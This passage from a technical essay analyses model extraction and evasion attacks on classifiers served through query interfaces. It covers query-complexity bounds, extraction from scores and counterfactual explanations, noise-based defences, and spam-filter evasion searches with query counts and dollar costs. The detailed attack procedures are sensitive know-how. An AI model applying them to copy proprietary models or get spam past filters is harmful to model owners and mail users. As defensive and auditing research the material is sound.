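The thousand groups of payments are an example of the structure measured by the star number, which Hanneke and Yang (2014) introduced in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*. The star number s of a class is the largest number of inputs x₁, …, xₛ for which the class contains classifiers h₀, h₁, …, hₛ such that, among these inputs, each hᵢ with i ≥ 1 disagrees with h₀ only on xᵢ. If h₀ is the target, a client that picks from these inputs can rule out hᵢ only by querying xᵢ. The star number is infinite if there are such sets of inputs of every size.

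A shattered set always has this property, so the star number is at least the VC dimension, but it can be far larger. Thresholds have a star number of 2, because only the nearest input on each side of the cut-off can change its label without another input changing too. Intervals have an infinite star number, because a very short interval can contain any one of the inputs and none of the others. If every interval must cover at least a fraction w of the range from 0 to 1, the star number is between ⌊2/w⌋ and ⌊2/w⌋ + 2.

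Hanneke and Yang consider a client with an unlimited supply of unlabelled inputs from the natural distribution, which may request the label of any it chooses. In the realizable case, if ε is below 1/9 and δ below 1/3, the number of labels it needs under the worst distribution is at least of order

max{min(s, 1/ε), d, log(1/ε)},

where the last term assumes an infinite class. It is at most of order

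min{s, d/ε, s·d/log s} · log(1/ε).

If the star number is finite, the number of labels the client needs grows only like log(1/ε). If the star number is infinite, the client needs at least on the order of 1/ε labels, and choosing its queries helps little in the worst case.

Linear filters with three or more features are in the second group. For any finite set of points on a circle, a straight line can separate any one point from the rest, so the star number is infinite for lines in the plane that need not pass through the origin. The company's filter has no constant term, but inputs whose last feature always equals 1 give it one, so its star number is infinite too. A client that picks from a pool of such inputs may have to query nearly all of them.

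The client may need fewer labels on real mail. Diakonikolas and colleagues cite earlier work showing that, for linear filters without a constant term and well-behaved distributions such as the normal, a client with a pool needs only on the order of n·log(1/ε) labels. They prove that, with a constant term, the client can do much better than with random examples only if the pool's size is exponential in a power of the number of features. Knowing something about the weights can also make up for the lack of constructed inputs. *Actively Learning Halfspaces without Synthetic Data* (2025) treats filters whose weights point in one of D known directions. Labelling a pool of m inputs then takes on the order of D + log m queries, where it could otherwise take m.

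### Inputs outside the pool

The star number is no longer the right measure when the client constructs its inputs. Suppose 1,000 points are spaced evenly around a circle, and a hidden line separates one of them, labeled "spam", from the rest. A client that can query only these points may need 999 queries to find the spam point. But the spam side of the line extends outward without limit, so a point far outside the circle in direction u is labeled "spam" if the spam point is within about 90° of u. Each such query can eliminate half of the remaining candidates, so about ten queries are enough to find the point.

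*On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) uses a similar picture to explain why lines in the plane are hard to learn from a pool and easy to learn with constructed queries. It also gives a short proof that a client can label any collection of points in the plane with few constructed queries. Every collection has a centre point such that any half-plane containing it also contains at least a third of the collection. If three queried points get the same label, every point in the triangle they form must have that label too, so the client can label those points without querying them. With at most seven queries constructed around the centre point, the client can label at least a twelfth of the remaining points. Repeating this labels a million points with about 1,100 queries at most. Intervals remain hard because the client has nothing to query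 outside the line of possible amounts.

The star number has no known equivalent for clients that construct their inputs instead of choosing them from a pool. Wang and Dughmi first tried the number of constructed queries that a helper who knew the target would need to prove its labels on a given set of inputs. But they then built a class in which two queries are always enough for the helper, while a client without help needs a number that grows like a power of 1/ε. They conjecture that fast learning is possible exactly when a fixed number of constructed queries can always halve the remaining labellings. Repeated halving does make learning fast, but the converse is open. An owner whose server accepts constructed inputs therefore has no general formula for the number of queries that a new class of classifiers would withstand. The counting bound gives a minimum for any class, but as the narrow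 interval shows, the actual requirement can be far higher.

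## How much each answer reveals

Making a near-perfect copy of the spam filter takes at least 842 queries if each answer is only a label, which carries at most one bit. Many servers return more than a label, and a server that deliberately falsifies some labels reveals less. The counting argument covers both cases.

### Answers with more than two values

If each answer has k possible values, an attack can branch k ways after each query, so N answers can distinguish at most kᴺ classifiers. Each answer therefore reveals at most log₂ k bits. The table applies this bound to a copy whose weights lie within 0.0001 of the filter's. Chandrasekaran and colleagues reached that distance with 900 label-only queries in their experiment.

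| Answer | Possible values | Bits, at most | Minimum number of queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 2 | 1 | 842 |
| Label or "not sure" | 3 | 1.58 | 531 |
| Probability to one decimal place | 11 | 3.46 | 244 |
| Probability to two decimal places | 101 | 6.66 | 127 |
| 32-bit number | 2³² | 32 | 27 |

A client may need more queries than these minimums, and if answers can be any length, the bound doesn't rule out learning every weight from one query. For example, if the 64 weights were whole numbers below 2³² and the server returned its exact sum, a client could send a single email with the features 1, 2³², 2⁶⁴ and so on. The sum, written in binary, would then list all the weights in blocks of 32 digits. No ordinary server returns numbers that long, so a real client needs more than one query, though not many.

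### Solving for the weights

Logistic regression is a linear classifier that turns its sum into a probability. With weights w and a constant b, it returns

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(w·x + b))).

We can rearrange this to ln(p/(1 − p)) = w·x + b. The client knows x and p, so each answer gives it a linear equation in the n weights and the constant. With n + 1 suitable inputs, the equations have exactly one solution. The simplest choice is an input of all zeros, which reveals b, followed by e₁, …, eₙ, which reveal b + w₁, …, b + wₙ. A spam filter with 64 features and a constant therefore takes 65 queries, which cost less than a cent. The copy is exact, so the number of queries does not depend on ε. The client also learns the scale of the weights, which it cannot learn from labels alone.

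Tramèr and colleagues point out that the client doesn't have to plan its queries, because n + 1 random inputs almost always give independent equations. This holds only if the inputs vary enough. If the mail consists of the emails e₁, …, e₆₄, as in the lower bound for random examples, the score for one email reveals only one weight. A client that has to wait for rare emails is then no better off with exact scores than with labels.

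The ten-class digit classifier that Tramèr and colleagues copied on Amazon has 65 parameters for each class, and they used 650 queries, one for each parameter. In principle, 65 answers with ten probabilities each would determine the classifier, because in the standard multiclass formula the logarithm of the ratio of two classes' probabilities is linear in the features.

Rounding the scores gives little protection. Suppose our filter, which has no constant term, returned probabilities rounded to two decimal places. A client could send the 64 inputs that have a 10 in one feature and 0 everywhere else, then solve the equations as if the probabilities were exact. If all filters are equally likely, the resulting copy disagrees with the filter on about 0.6% of emails. A client that sees only labels needs at least 319 queries to reach even a 1% error.

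Equation solving does not work for decision trees, where the confidence reflects how the training examples on the input's path were labelled. But different paths often have different confidences, so a client can use the confidence to recognise which path an input took. Tramèr and colleagues reconstructed whole trees by searching for inputs that changed the path. Chandrasekaran and colleagues later copied trees from labels alone. For a tree that predicts income, this took 244,188 queries, compared with 18,323 using confidences, and the copy was 80.2% accurate, compared with 81.2% for the original. For a small tree that classifies irises, it took 361 queries instead of 246. Removing confidences therefore increases the number of queries a client needs, by a factor of up to 100 in the tests by Tramèr and colleagues, but does not make copying impossible.

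### Explanations that reveal the boundary

Some servers also explain their decisions. A counterfactual explanation is an input close to the client's own that gets the other label. For example, a bank might say that it would have approved the loan if the applicant's income had been €2,000 higher. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) gives the number of such answers that determine a linear classifier. It assumes that the server returns the nearest point with the other label and that the client knows how the server measures distance.

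The counterfactual, the nearest input with the other label, lies on the boundary. If the boundary is flat and the server uses ordinary straight-line distance, the step from the original input to the counterfactual is perpendicular to the boundary and so parallel to the weight vector. For example, suppose a classifier accepts inputs with 2x₁ − x₂ ≥ 3. A client that sends (0, 0) receives (1.2, −0.6). The direction of this step, (2, −1), gives the weights up to scale. Substituting the counterfactual gives the constant, 2 × 1.2 + 0.6 = 3. A single counterfactual therefore determines a flat boundary for any number of features, and one label shows which side the classifier accepts.

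The same is true of every distance measure that has a gradient everywhere except at zero. It is not true of the sum of absolute changes, which many explanation tools use because it produces explanations that change few features. In the example, the server would return (1.5, 0), changing only the feature with the larger weight. The client learns one point on the boundary, but many lines pass through that point. Each counterfactual then supplies one linear equation, just as a score does. Otto and colleagues show that n + 1 counterfactuals are usually enough. The first reveals the direction in which the server moves inputs, and the client uses it to choose n more inputs whose counterfactuals are linearly independent. With 64 features, using this distance raises the number of queries from one to 65.

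An owner can also return a robust counterfactual, which lies a fixed margin beyond the boundary so that small changes don't reverse the label again. A client that knows the margin can subtract it, but needs one extra label for each counterfactual to learn which side of the boundary it started on, which doubles the number of queries. Otto and colleagues describe this as additional privacy, though going from 65 queries to 130 would add less than a cent to the bill.

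Counterfactuals help even a client that cannot choose its inputs. If the nearest input with the other label is at distance r, the client learns from one answer that every input closer than r has the same label as its own. A decision tree's boundary consists of flat pieces at the cut-offs where the tree splits. A nearest counterfactual lies on one of these pieces, so it can reveal a cut-off exactly, while a binary search with labels only narrows the range. Otto and colleagues cite 2025 work by Khouna and others that uses counterfactuals to reconstruct trees exactly and bounds the number of queries this takes.

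### Labels and counterfactuals on seven datasets

*Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* (Gaikwad, 2026) compares the two kinds of answer experimentally. A simulated client queried logistic regressions for seven tasks, sending random inputs from a pool and training its own logistic regression on the answers. In one version it received only labels. In the other, each label came with the nearest point on the far side of the boundary, and the client added these points to its training data.

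Gaikwad fitted the error after N queries with a power law proportional to N^(−a) for labels alone and an exponential proportional to e^(−βN) for counterfactuals. The last column gives the factor by which counterfactuals reduced the number of queries needed to reach 2% error.

| Task | Features | Labels only: a | Counterfactuals: β | Saving at 2% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 68 | 0.80 | 0.0051 | over 25 |
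| Type of question | 384 | 1.12 | 0.0016 | 40 |
| Sentiment | 384 | 0.60 | 0.00037 | 200 |
| Toxic comments | 384 | 0.60 | 0.00032 | 200 |
| Sports news | 384 | 0.58 | 0.00026 | about 5 |
| Digits, 1 or 7 | 784 | 0.56 | 0.00050 | about 5 |
| T-shirts or pullovers | 784 | 0.32 | 0.00061 | about 10 |

An exponent of 0.60 means that ten times as many labels reduce the error by a factor of four. With counterfactuals and β = 0.0051, the error should halve every 136 queries, but the income data don't really follow this pattern. The error fell from 1.8% after 200 queries to 0.1% after 1,000 and 0.006% after 5,000. It shrank by a similar factor each time the number of queries rose fivefold, which looks more like a power law than an exponential.

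On the income data, Gaikwad also tested a client that received only labels but picked the inputs its copy was least certain about. After 1,000 queries its error was 0.6%, compared with 2.4% for random inputs and 0.1% with counterfactuals. The savings in the table are relative to random inputs, so some would be smaller if measured against a client that chose its inputs well.

In another respect, the experiment greatly understates how much counterfactuals reveal. Gaikwad's server used straight-line distance and returned exact projections onto the boundary, so one answer would have been enough to determine each target, by the theorem of Otto and colleagues. The simulated client had a 12.4% error on the income data after five answers because it treated the counterfactuals as ordinary training examples instead of using them to solve for the boundary.

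### Declining to answer

Gaikwad mainly studies a server that may decline some queries, either at random or whenever an input lies close to the boundary. Declining near the boundary protects against a client that already knows the classifier and wants an accepted input there, such as a fraudster who wants to move as much money as possible. In 200 simulated trials, such a client always succeeded when the server declined 30% of queries at random and never succeeded when it declined queries near the boundary. The second result was certain in advance, because the server declined every input the client could send.

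A refusal near the boundary gives information to a client that wants to copy the classifier. Gaikwad argues that copying takes on the order of d·log(1/ε) queries when refusals occur near the boundary, compared with d/ε in the worst case when they are random. The proof of the d/ε rate assumes that the client reaches rare inputs only as often as they occur naturally, so it does not cover a client that constructs its inputs. For linear filters, such a client achieves the d·log(1/ε) rate with labels alone. Adding "not sure" as a third answer can reduce the minimum number of queries it needs only from 842 to 531.

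### Labels with random errors

An owner can also make answers less informative by falsifying some of them. Suppose that the server reverses each label with a fixed probability ρ below one half, and makes a new random decision for every query. The client can send each input r times and keep the more frequent label. By Hoeffding's inequality, the majority is wrong with probability at most e^(−r(1 − 2ρ)²/2). If the attack needs the labels of q different inputs, the chance that any of the q votes goes wrong is at most q times as large. This is no more than δ if

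r ≥ 2·ln(q/δ)/(1 − 2ρ)².

Voting therefore multiplies the number of queries by ln(q/δ)/(1 − 2ρ)², up to a constant factor. Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove the same result with a constant of 8 instead of 2.

With 900 inputs, ρ = 0.4 and δ = 0.01, the client has to send each input 571 times. The attack that cost nine cents without noise now takes about 514,000 queries and costs $51. Voting uses more queries than necessary because it makes each label almost certain before the attack continues. A binary search can instead assign a probability to every possible position of the boundary and update them after each answer. Chandrasekaran and colleagues used a noise-tolerant version of the method that splits the problem into 63 searches. With ρ = 0.4, it came within 0.0001 of the weights of the digit classifier after 36,546 queries, which cost $3.65. Their runs with noise took at most 20 minutes.

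A label that is wrong with probability ρ carries at most 1 − H(ρ) bits, where H is the function from the bound for shattered sets. For ρ = 0.4 this is 0.029 bits, so the minimum number of queries rises from 842 to about 29,000. The experiment used only a quarter more than this minimum, so no method could have used far fewer queries.

This defence would harm honest clients far more than the attacker. With ρ = 0.4, the mail provider would receive 4,000 wrong labels a day, making the service useless to it. With ρ = 0.1, it would still receive 1,000, while the minimum number of queries the attacker needs would less than double, to about 1,600.

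The owner could stop simple voting by always giving the same email the same answer, right or wrong. But multiplying all the features by 1.001 produces a new input with the same true label, so a client that constructs its inputs can still collect independent answers.

### Errors near the boundary

Noise protects the filter better if it depends on the input. In 2014, Alabdulmohsin and two colleagues proposed a server that answers each query with new weights, drawn from a normal distribution around those of a good filter. Emails far from the boundary get the same label almost every time, while an email on the boundary gets each label about half the time.

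Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested this defence against attacks that choose their queries. These attacks construct inputs ever closer to the boundary, because the label is still in doubt only there, but the server's labels near the boundary are almost random. The attacks failed to recover the filter, even with voting.

The voting formula shows why. Suppose the random weights have an average length of about 1 and a standard deviation of σ in each coordinate. An input at a small angle φ from the boundary gets the wrong label with probability about

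1/2 − φ/(σ√(2π)).

If we substitute this for ρ, the number of repetitions becomes πσ²·ln(q/δ)/φ². Halving the angle φ quadruples the repetitions, so the number of queries the client needs grows like 1/ε² instead of log(1/ε).

A client can still approximate the filter without aiming for the boundary. Chandrasekaran and colleagues sent inputs in random directions, multiplied each by its label (1 or −1), and added up the results. The parts perpendicular to the weights cancel on average, while the parts along the weights accumulate, so the sum points towards the weights. In their tests, this method came within a distance of about 0.1 of the weights with at most 10,000 queries, and within 0.001 with about 10 million. If all directions are equally likely, these distances mean errors of 3.2% and 0.03%. At the mail provider's 10,000 answers a day, a client would need a day to reach the first and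 nearly three years to reach the second. With this kind of noise, a client that chooses its inputs loses the logarithmic rate, so a cap on queries is useful again.

The client can do better than random directions by measuring how often an input gets each label. Near the boundary, the fraction of "spam" answers depends on the input's distance from the boundary, so repeating a query gives the client an approximate score. After a rough search for the boundary, it can measure 63 perpendicular directions in this way and solve for the weights. If all directions are equally likely and the defence changes a fraction U of honest clients' labels, the copy's error after N such queries is about

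U·√(99/N).

The 99 is 63·π/2. No client can do much better than this, because a small change in the weights changes the probability of each answer only slightly. For N = 10,000, the error is about a tenth of U. If the company wanted to sell 10,000 answers and keep the error of every copy above 1%, it would have to mislabel about 10% of honest clients' emails. With a cap of 500 answers, about 2% would be enough. The company would mislabel fewer honest emails if little real mail fell near the boundary, but the copy's mistakes there would then matter less too.

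### What noise costs honest clients

Wang, Yang and Ding (2025) developed a general framework for this trade-off, called Model Privacy. They weigh the error of the client's copy against the utility loss. For a label-only classifier, the utility loss is the fraction U of honest clients' labels that the defence changes. They then compare defences with the same utility loss.

Wang and colleagues prove that, for linear classifiers and clients with random examples, independent errors hardly help the server. As long as the server falsifies fewer than half of the labels, the copy's error falls like 1/n with the number n of examples, just as it does with correct labels. If the server instead shifts the boundary by a constant, the copy's error remains of order U however many examples the client collects, because the copy converges to the shifted boundary.

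This guarantee is less useful in practice than it seems because it measures the copy against the hidden original, which honest clients never see either. A rival that copies the shifted filter has exactly the service that paying customers get, and the shifted filter is the one a spammer needs to copy too. A client that knew the size of the shift could also undo it.

For servers that return numbers, Wang and colleagues found a defence that can harm the copy more than it harms honest clients. It targets a client that fits polynomials and picks their degree automatically. The server adds small errors that follow a high-degree polynomial, and the client fits this polynomial instead of the simpler true one. In simulations with a quadratic target, this was the only one of five defences that made the copy's error larger than the utility loss. But the server has to see all the queries before it answers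 any, and has to know how the client will analyse the answers.

They also tested defences for a hate-speech detector trained on 159,566 online comments, which returned the probability that a comment was toxic. Without a defence, a client paying one cent per query could reach 90% of the detector's performance for $10, or for about $50 if it had to use comments from a different source. Randomly shuffling some of the probabilities made little difference. A defence called Misleading Shift, which raises the score of whichever class is most common among the client's queries, caused the client to train a copy that put nearly all comments in one class. The client in these experiments trained on the altered probabilities without correcting them, but a client that suspected a constant shift could estimate it from a few comments of its own and subtract it.

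*ModelGuard* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the client knows the defence and tries to reverse it. The system protects image classifiers that return a probability for every class. It gives many different inputs the same answer rather than adding random noise, which a client could average out by repeating its queries. For each class, the server keeps a list of earlier probability vectors. When a new image arrives, the server checks the list for the image's most likely class and returns the first vector that is close enough to the true one. If there is none, it returns the true vector and adds it to the end of the list. Because the server returns the first match rather than the closest, the same image always gets the same answer, even after the list has grown. The most likely class never changes, and the absolute changes to the probabilities add up to at most 1, out of a possible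 2.

Tang and colleagues tested each defence against several attacks, the strongest of which usually used 50,000 real images. One attack built a table of possible true answers and the altered answers they would produce, then replaced each altered answer with the average of the true ones that matched it. It defeated several older defences almost completely. For a classifier with 256 kinds of object, one of these defences reduced the copy's accuracy from 83.0% to 66.2% when the client used the altered answers directly, but only to 82.8% when the client used this attack. The next table gives the accuracy of the best copy that any of the attacks produced.

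| Images | Original | Copy from true probabilities | Copy from labels only | Copy under ModelGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 kinds of object | 85.7% | 83.0% | 75.8% | 75.2% |
| 200 bird species | 82.2% | 71.3% | 53.3% | 55.6% |
| 100 small-image classes | 75.1% | 66.0% | 61.2% | 59.7% |
| 10 small-image classes | 93.7% | 87.9% | 86.2% | 85.4% |

ModelGuard protects the classifiers about as well as hiding the probabilities altogether, while still giving honest clients approximate probabilities. It cannot do better, because it leaves the labels unaltered. Three of the copies made under ModelGuard are slightly worse than those made from labels alone, but the client could discard the probabilities and run the label-only attack. The same limit applies to any defence that always returns the correct label. An owner who wants copies to be worse than label-only ones has to give honest clients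 some wrong labels or sell them fewer answers.

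## Prior knowledge and goals short of a full copy

A low cap protects the filter only from clients that depend on its answers. Premise 3 assumes that they do, because the client starts out knowing only the hypothesis class, and the mail and the filter are the ones used in the lower bound. Premise 5 assumes that a client with a poor copy can't do harm. Many real clients know more than the hypothesis class, and some don't need a copy.

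### One trained network is not the worst case

A network with a million weights can belong to a class whose VC dimension is in the millions. For such a class, the lower bound on average error after 10,000 answers to random queries is almost 50%, which is close to guessing. But the bound shows only that some network in the class is this hard to copy. The same class also contains networks that give every email the same label, and others that behave exactly like a linear filter with 64 weights.

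A client doesn't have to know in advance which kind of classifier it faces. It can fit a linear classifier first and test it on fresh random examples. If the copy's error is above 1%, 459 examples will include at least one disagreement with 99% probability, whatever the class. If the linear copy fails, the client tries a richer class. With up to ten classes to try, each test needs 688 examples to keep the total risk of accepting a bad copy at 1%. When the target is simple, the client stops early, and the number of examples it needs doesn't depend on the dimension of the largest class.

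The inputs may also be easier than the worst case. Suppose all mail consists of 50 equally common kinds, such as receipts or newsletters, and the target gives every email of the same kind the same label. A client that can tell the kinds apart can remember the label of each kind it has seen and guess at random for the others. After 200 random examples, its average error is at most half of 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 0.9%, even if the target is a network with a billion weights.

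Restricting the distribution can even make an impossible learning problem possible. Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, studies learners whose classifier must stay correct when someone alters a few bits of an input. Unless the class is trivial, no learner can do this for every distribution, even if only one bit may change. The proof uses what Gourdeau calls a "quite unnatural distribution". If similar inputs have similar probabilities, a learner can do this for rules that require several features to appear together, as long as the number of altered bits is at most logarithmic in the input length.

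### Twenty known features

Prior knowledge can shrink the class itself. Suppose a spam filter has 10,000 features, one per word, and a weight for each. The class of linear filters on these features has dimension 10,000. But the company did not train the weights one by one. It used a public table A to turn the 10,000 word counts x into scores on 20 topics, z = Ax, and then trained a linear classifier with 20 weights v on the scores. The filter's sum is

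w·x = v·(Ax) = v·z.

A client that has the same table needs to learn only v, so its problem has dimension 20. The next table shows the earlier bounds recomputed for both cases. The binary search figures assume that all directions in the space the client searches are equally likely.

| | 10,000 unknown weights | 20 unknown weights |
|---|---|---|
| Random examples at which the floor on average error falls to 1% | 184,000 | 350 |
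| Random examples that guarantee an average error of 1% | 1 million | 2,000 |
| Chosen queries for a 1% error by binary search | 130,000 | 153 |
| Exact scores that determine the weights | 10,000 | 20 |

If the company calculated with 10,000 weights, it would think that capping a client at 10,000 answers leaves an average error of at least 18% in the worst case. But a client with the table is guaranteed an average error of at most 0.2% from the same number of random answers.

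It also helps if the client knows only that at most 20 of the 10,000 words have a nonzero weight, but not which ones. There are about 2²⁰⁵ ways to choose 20 words, and by the Sauer–Shelah lemma, each choice allows at most (em/20)²⁰ labellings of m emails. The product of these two numbers bounds how many labellings the class can produce. Shattering m emails requires 2ᵐ labellings, which exceeds that bound once m reaches 313. The dimension is therefore at most 312, far closer to 20 than to 10,000.

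A public pretrained network can serve as the table. Already trained on a large set of images or text, it turns each new input into a list of useful features. If the owner built a classifier on top of such a network and the client correctly guesses which one, the client has to learn only the owner's additions. If the client picks a different network, its features may not be enough to reproduce the target exactly, in which case the copy's error can't fall below that of the best classifier on those features. An inexact copy may still be good enough for a rival that wants a working product.

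Papers on these attacks rarely account for this advantage. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) reviews 47 papers on copying image classifiers. Attackers commonly start from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, but many papers do not report whether the attacker did. An attack in such a paper may therefore have needed few queries because its network was pretrained. Oliynyk and colleagues also sorted the attacks by the data the attacker used, and found the least work on attackers with data for the same task from a different source, which they consider perhaps the most practical case.

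### How much comes from the client's own data

*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of an attack's success comes from the attacker's own data. In the basic attack, the attacker held a random, unlabeled part of the target's training data. The attacker sent only these inputs to the target, received a probability for every class, and trained a copy on the answers. One target sorted small photographs into ten classes, and the other judged whether one sentence follows from another.

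| | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Copy from 10% of the training data | 79.2% | 77.9% |
| Copy from 50% of the training data | 92.1% | 81.9% |
| Target | 95.5% | 83.6% |

Other clients added queries from elsewhere, such as random images, photographs from other collections or meaningless strings of words, until the total equalled the size of the training set. This raised the accuracy of the copied photograph classifier by up to 50% for a client with 1% of the training data, but by no more than 1.4% for a client with half of it. Clients with none of the data mostly did much better than guessing. Clients that relied on random images or random text did far worse than the others, while one that generated its own images did well but used 20 million queries.

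Unrelated queries help only if the target's behaviour on them resembles its behaviour on ordinary inputs. To test this, Shafran and colleagues changed the targets so that a separate, fake classifier answered whenever the real one had low confidence. The extra queries then helped much less, and in some cases the copy was worse than one trained without them. This change made less difference for some of the text queries, which were similar to the real data.

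The researchers also trained copies on three kinds of labels for the same inputs: the target's probabilities, its predicted classes, and the correct answers from the original dataset. All three copies learned at about the same speed and were about equally accurate. Shafran and colleagues conclude that for a client with good data, the target is merely a "labeling oracle", and that people often exaggerate the threat of extraction. Such a client could pay human annotators instead. Labelling all 60,000 photographs in the collection would cost about $2,400, so the attack with 20 million queries saves money only if a query costs less than $0.00012. At the spam filter's price of $0.0001, it would save only about $400. A client with 3,000 suitable photographs could pay up to 80 cents per answer without spending more than the $2,400 needed to label the whole collection, but human annotators would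 label those 3,000 for about four cents each.

This is a good reply to an owner who worries about a rival with plenty of data. A cap on queries would keep the rival from using the owner's labels, but not from building a similar product. The reply is weaker where labels are expensive, as Shafran and colleagues acknowledge for medical data. It also does not apply to a spammer who wants to know the filter's mistakes, because human annotators would label the spam correctly and would not show which spam gets through. The experiments measured accuracy rather than agreement with the target.

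The experiment's design may also have made the three kinds of labels look more alike than they usually are, because the inputs came from the target's own training set, where a well-trained network is almost always right. On new photographs, this target is wrong about 4.5% of the time, so its labels would differ more from the correct ones.

Researchers disagree about how easily a client can get suitable data. Shafran and colleagues treat everyday photographs as practically free, because anyone can collect them from the internet. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025) assumes that a client can rarely find data similar to the target's, so its attack uses no real data. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey that includes its own extraction experiments, concludes that a client with few queries and quite different data can still recover "meaningful functional behavior".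 This falls short of a copy as good as the original, and it fits the finding that clients without the target's data still do better than guessing. An owner still cannot rely on clients lacking the target's data, because Wang and colleagues' client cheaply came close to a hate-speech detector's performance even with comments from a different source.

### Measuring one rate

Some clients want to know only one number. A rival bank may want the share of applicants that a lender's classifier accepts, because this shows how much risk the lender takes. The client sends m random applications and calculates the share accepted. By Hoeffding's inequality, this share is within ε of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ if

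m ≥ (1/(2ε²))·ln(2/δ).

*QUEEN* misapplied this formula as a limit on copying. It is valid here without the VC dimension because the client does not choose a classifier after seeing the answers. For a tolerance of five percentage points and 95% confidence, 738 queries are enough for a classifier of any complexity. If the labels are as unpredictable as coin tosses, no method based on random queries can use far fewer, because the task is again to detect a slight bias in a coin.

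For a simple class, measuring an acceptance rate can take fewer queries by copying the classifier than by estimating the rate directly. If a copy disagrees with the target on 1% of inputs, their acceptance rates differ by at most one percentage point, and the client can run the copy on as many unlabelled applications as it likes. A direct estimate from m queries has an average error of at most 1/(2√m). For a class of VC dimension 64, the method of Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth guarantees an average error of at most 64/(m + 1). To guarantee an average error of 1%, the direct estimate needs 2,500 queries and copying needs 6,399, but for 0.1% they need 250,000 and 63,999. Copying needs fewer queries when the tolerated error is below about 0.4%. For a class of dimension 200,000, copying would need 20 million queries to guarantee 1%, while the direct estimate would still need 2,500.

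### An email that gets through

A spammer wants an email that passes the filter and still sells the product. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) formalizes this problem. The spammer starts with an ideal email, which the filter blocks, and some legitimate email that passes. Changing feature i of the ideal email by one unit has a cost aᵢ, for instance because the message becomes less persuasive, and an altered email's cost is the sum over its changes. The task is to find an email that passes at close to the lowest possible cost. Unlike PAC learning, the problem involves no distribution over emails, and the spammer doesn't need to know how the filter treats other emails.

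Lowd and Meek proved that if the filter is linear and its features can take any value, the spammer can get within a factor of 1 + ε of the lowest cost for any ε > 0. The number of queries is polynomial, meaning bounded by a fixed power of the number of features and of the number of digits needed to write down the filter and the two starting emails. The proof works because changing one feature is enough. A unit of change in feature i moves the filter's sum by |wᵢ| and adds aᵢ to the cost, so the lowest-cost way across the boundary is to change only the feature with the largest |wᵢ|/aᵢ. Their algorithm estimates the weights to find this feature, then uses a binary search to determine how far to change it.

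A weaker result holds for features that are either present or absent, such as words. If every change counts equally, the spammer can find an email that passes the filter with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The spammer starts from the legitimate email and lists all the ways it differs from the ideal spam. The spammer then repeatedly undoes one change, or replaces two changes with a single new one, whenever the resulting email still passes. If an email with fewer than half as many changes would also pass, at least one of its changes must help more than some two of the current ones together, so the spammer can still make a replacement. When no step works, the current email therefore has at most twice the minimum number of changes.

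Lowd and Meek tested this method on two spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, with almost 290,000 features. The simulated spammer knew only a list of English words. With the 1,000 most common words, it typically needed about 10,000 queries and 12 changed words for one filter, and 25,000 queries and 34 changed words for the other. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, it needed 119,000 and 261,000 queries but changed fewer words. The number of changed words was within 17% of the minimum in more than half the runs, and never more than 50% above it. These figures exclude runs in which the spammer found no word that affected the label (16% for one filter and 28% for the other).

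In the worst case, copying a linear filter with 290,000 features to within 1% error takes at least 267,000 chosen queries. The spammer with the short list usually succeeded with less than a tenth as many, which cost between one and three dollars at our company's price.

The spammer does not need to estimate the weights. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) describes how to search directly for a low-cost email that passes. A simple search of this kind works against our filter with 64 weights. Suppose the spammer knows one change to its ideal email that passes and costs 1,000 units, and that no change costing less than one unit passes. It can raise or lower each feature, which gives 128 directions. It tries them in random order and tracks C, the lowest cost of any change that has passed so far. In each new direction, it tries a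 change costing C/1.1. If this fails, that direction can't reduce the cost by more than about a tenth, and the spammer drops it. If the change passes, seven more queries find the lowest cost in that direction to within 10%.

Only a direction with a lower cost than all earlier ones requires those seven extra queries, and if the directions are tried in random order, this happens fewer than five times on average. The search therefore takes about 160 queries and ends within 10% of the lowest possible cost. Any method needs at least 319 queries to guarantee a 1% copy of this filter. A cap of 300 would practically rule out such a copy if all filters were equally likely, but the spammer would usually finish the search with about 140 queries left.

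The gap can be much larger for other classifiers. Nelson and colleagues consider classifiers where the inputs with one of the two labels form a convex region, which contains the straight line between any two of its points. Learning such a region can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of features. Finding an input that passes with close to the smallest possible change takes only polynomially many, when the size of a change is a weighted sum of the changes to each feature. The classifier remains "largely unspecified" at the end of the search. Many classifiers may still fit the answers, but the spammer needs only one email that is a good choice under all of them.

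### Testing a property without learning the classifier

Other clients want to know whether a classifier has a certain property. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Ron studied this kind of problem, called property testing, in 1998. A tester must distinguish functions that have the property from functions that differ substantially from every function that has it. It may give either answer for functions in between.

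For example, a client may want to know whether a bank's classifier ignores an applicant's sex. It can send random applications twice each, once unchanged and once with only the sex changed, and compare the answers. If the change would alter the decision for at least 1% of applicants, 459 such pairs will include at least one altered decision with 99% probability. This takes 918 queries, whatever the VC dimension. Detecting an effect on a fraction ε of applicants with probability 1 − δ takes about (1/ε)·ln(1/δ) pairs. This grows more slowly than the 1/ε² needed to measure a rate to within ε, because one altered decision is enough to show that the classifier uses sex. If the classifier ignores sex, the test will never wrongly indicate otherwise. The results don't let the client predict which applicants the bank will accept.

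### Audits under a cap

Auditors use the same kind of query to check classifiers for discrimination. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, and Ajarra and Basu (2026) note in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* that the EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act also impose auditing requirements. One common measure, statistical parity, compares the shares of applicants accepted from different groups. An auditor can estimate each share directly with on the order of 1/ε² queries per group, or copy the classifier and examine the copy. Ajarra and Basu estimate that copying takes on the order of d/ε² queries.

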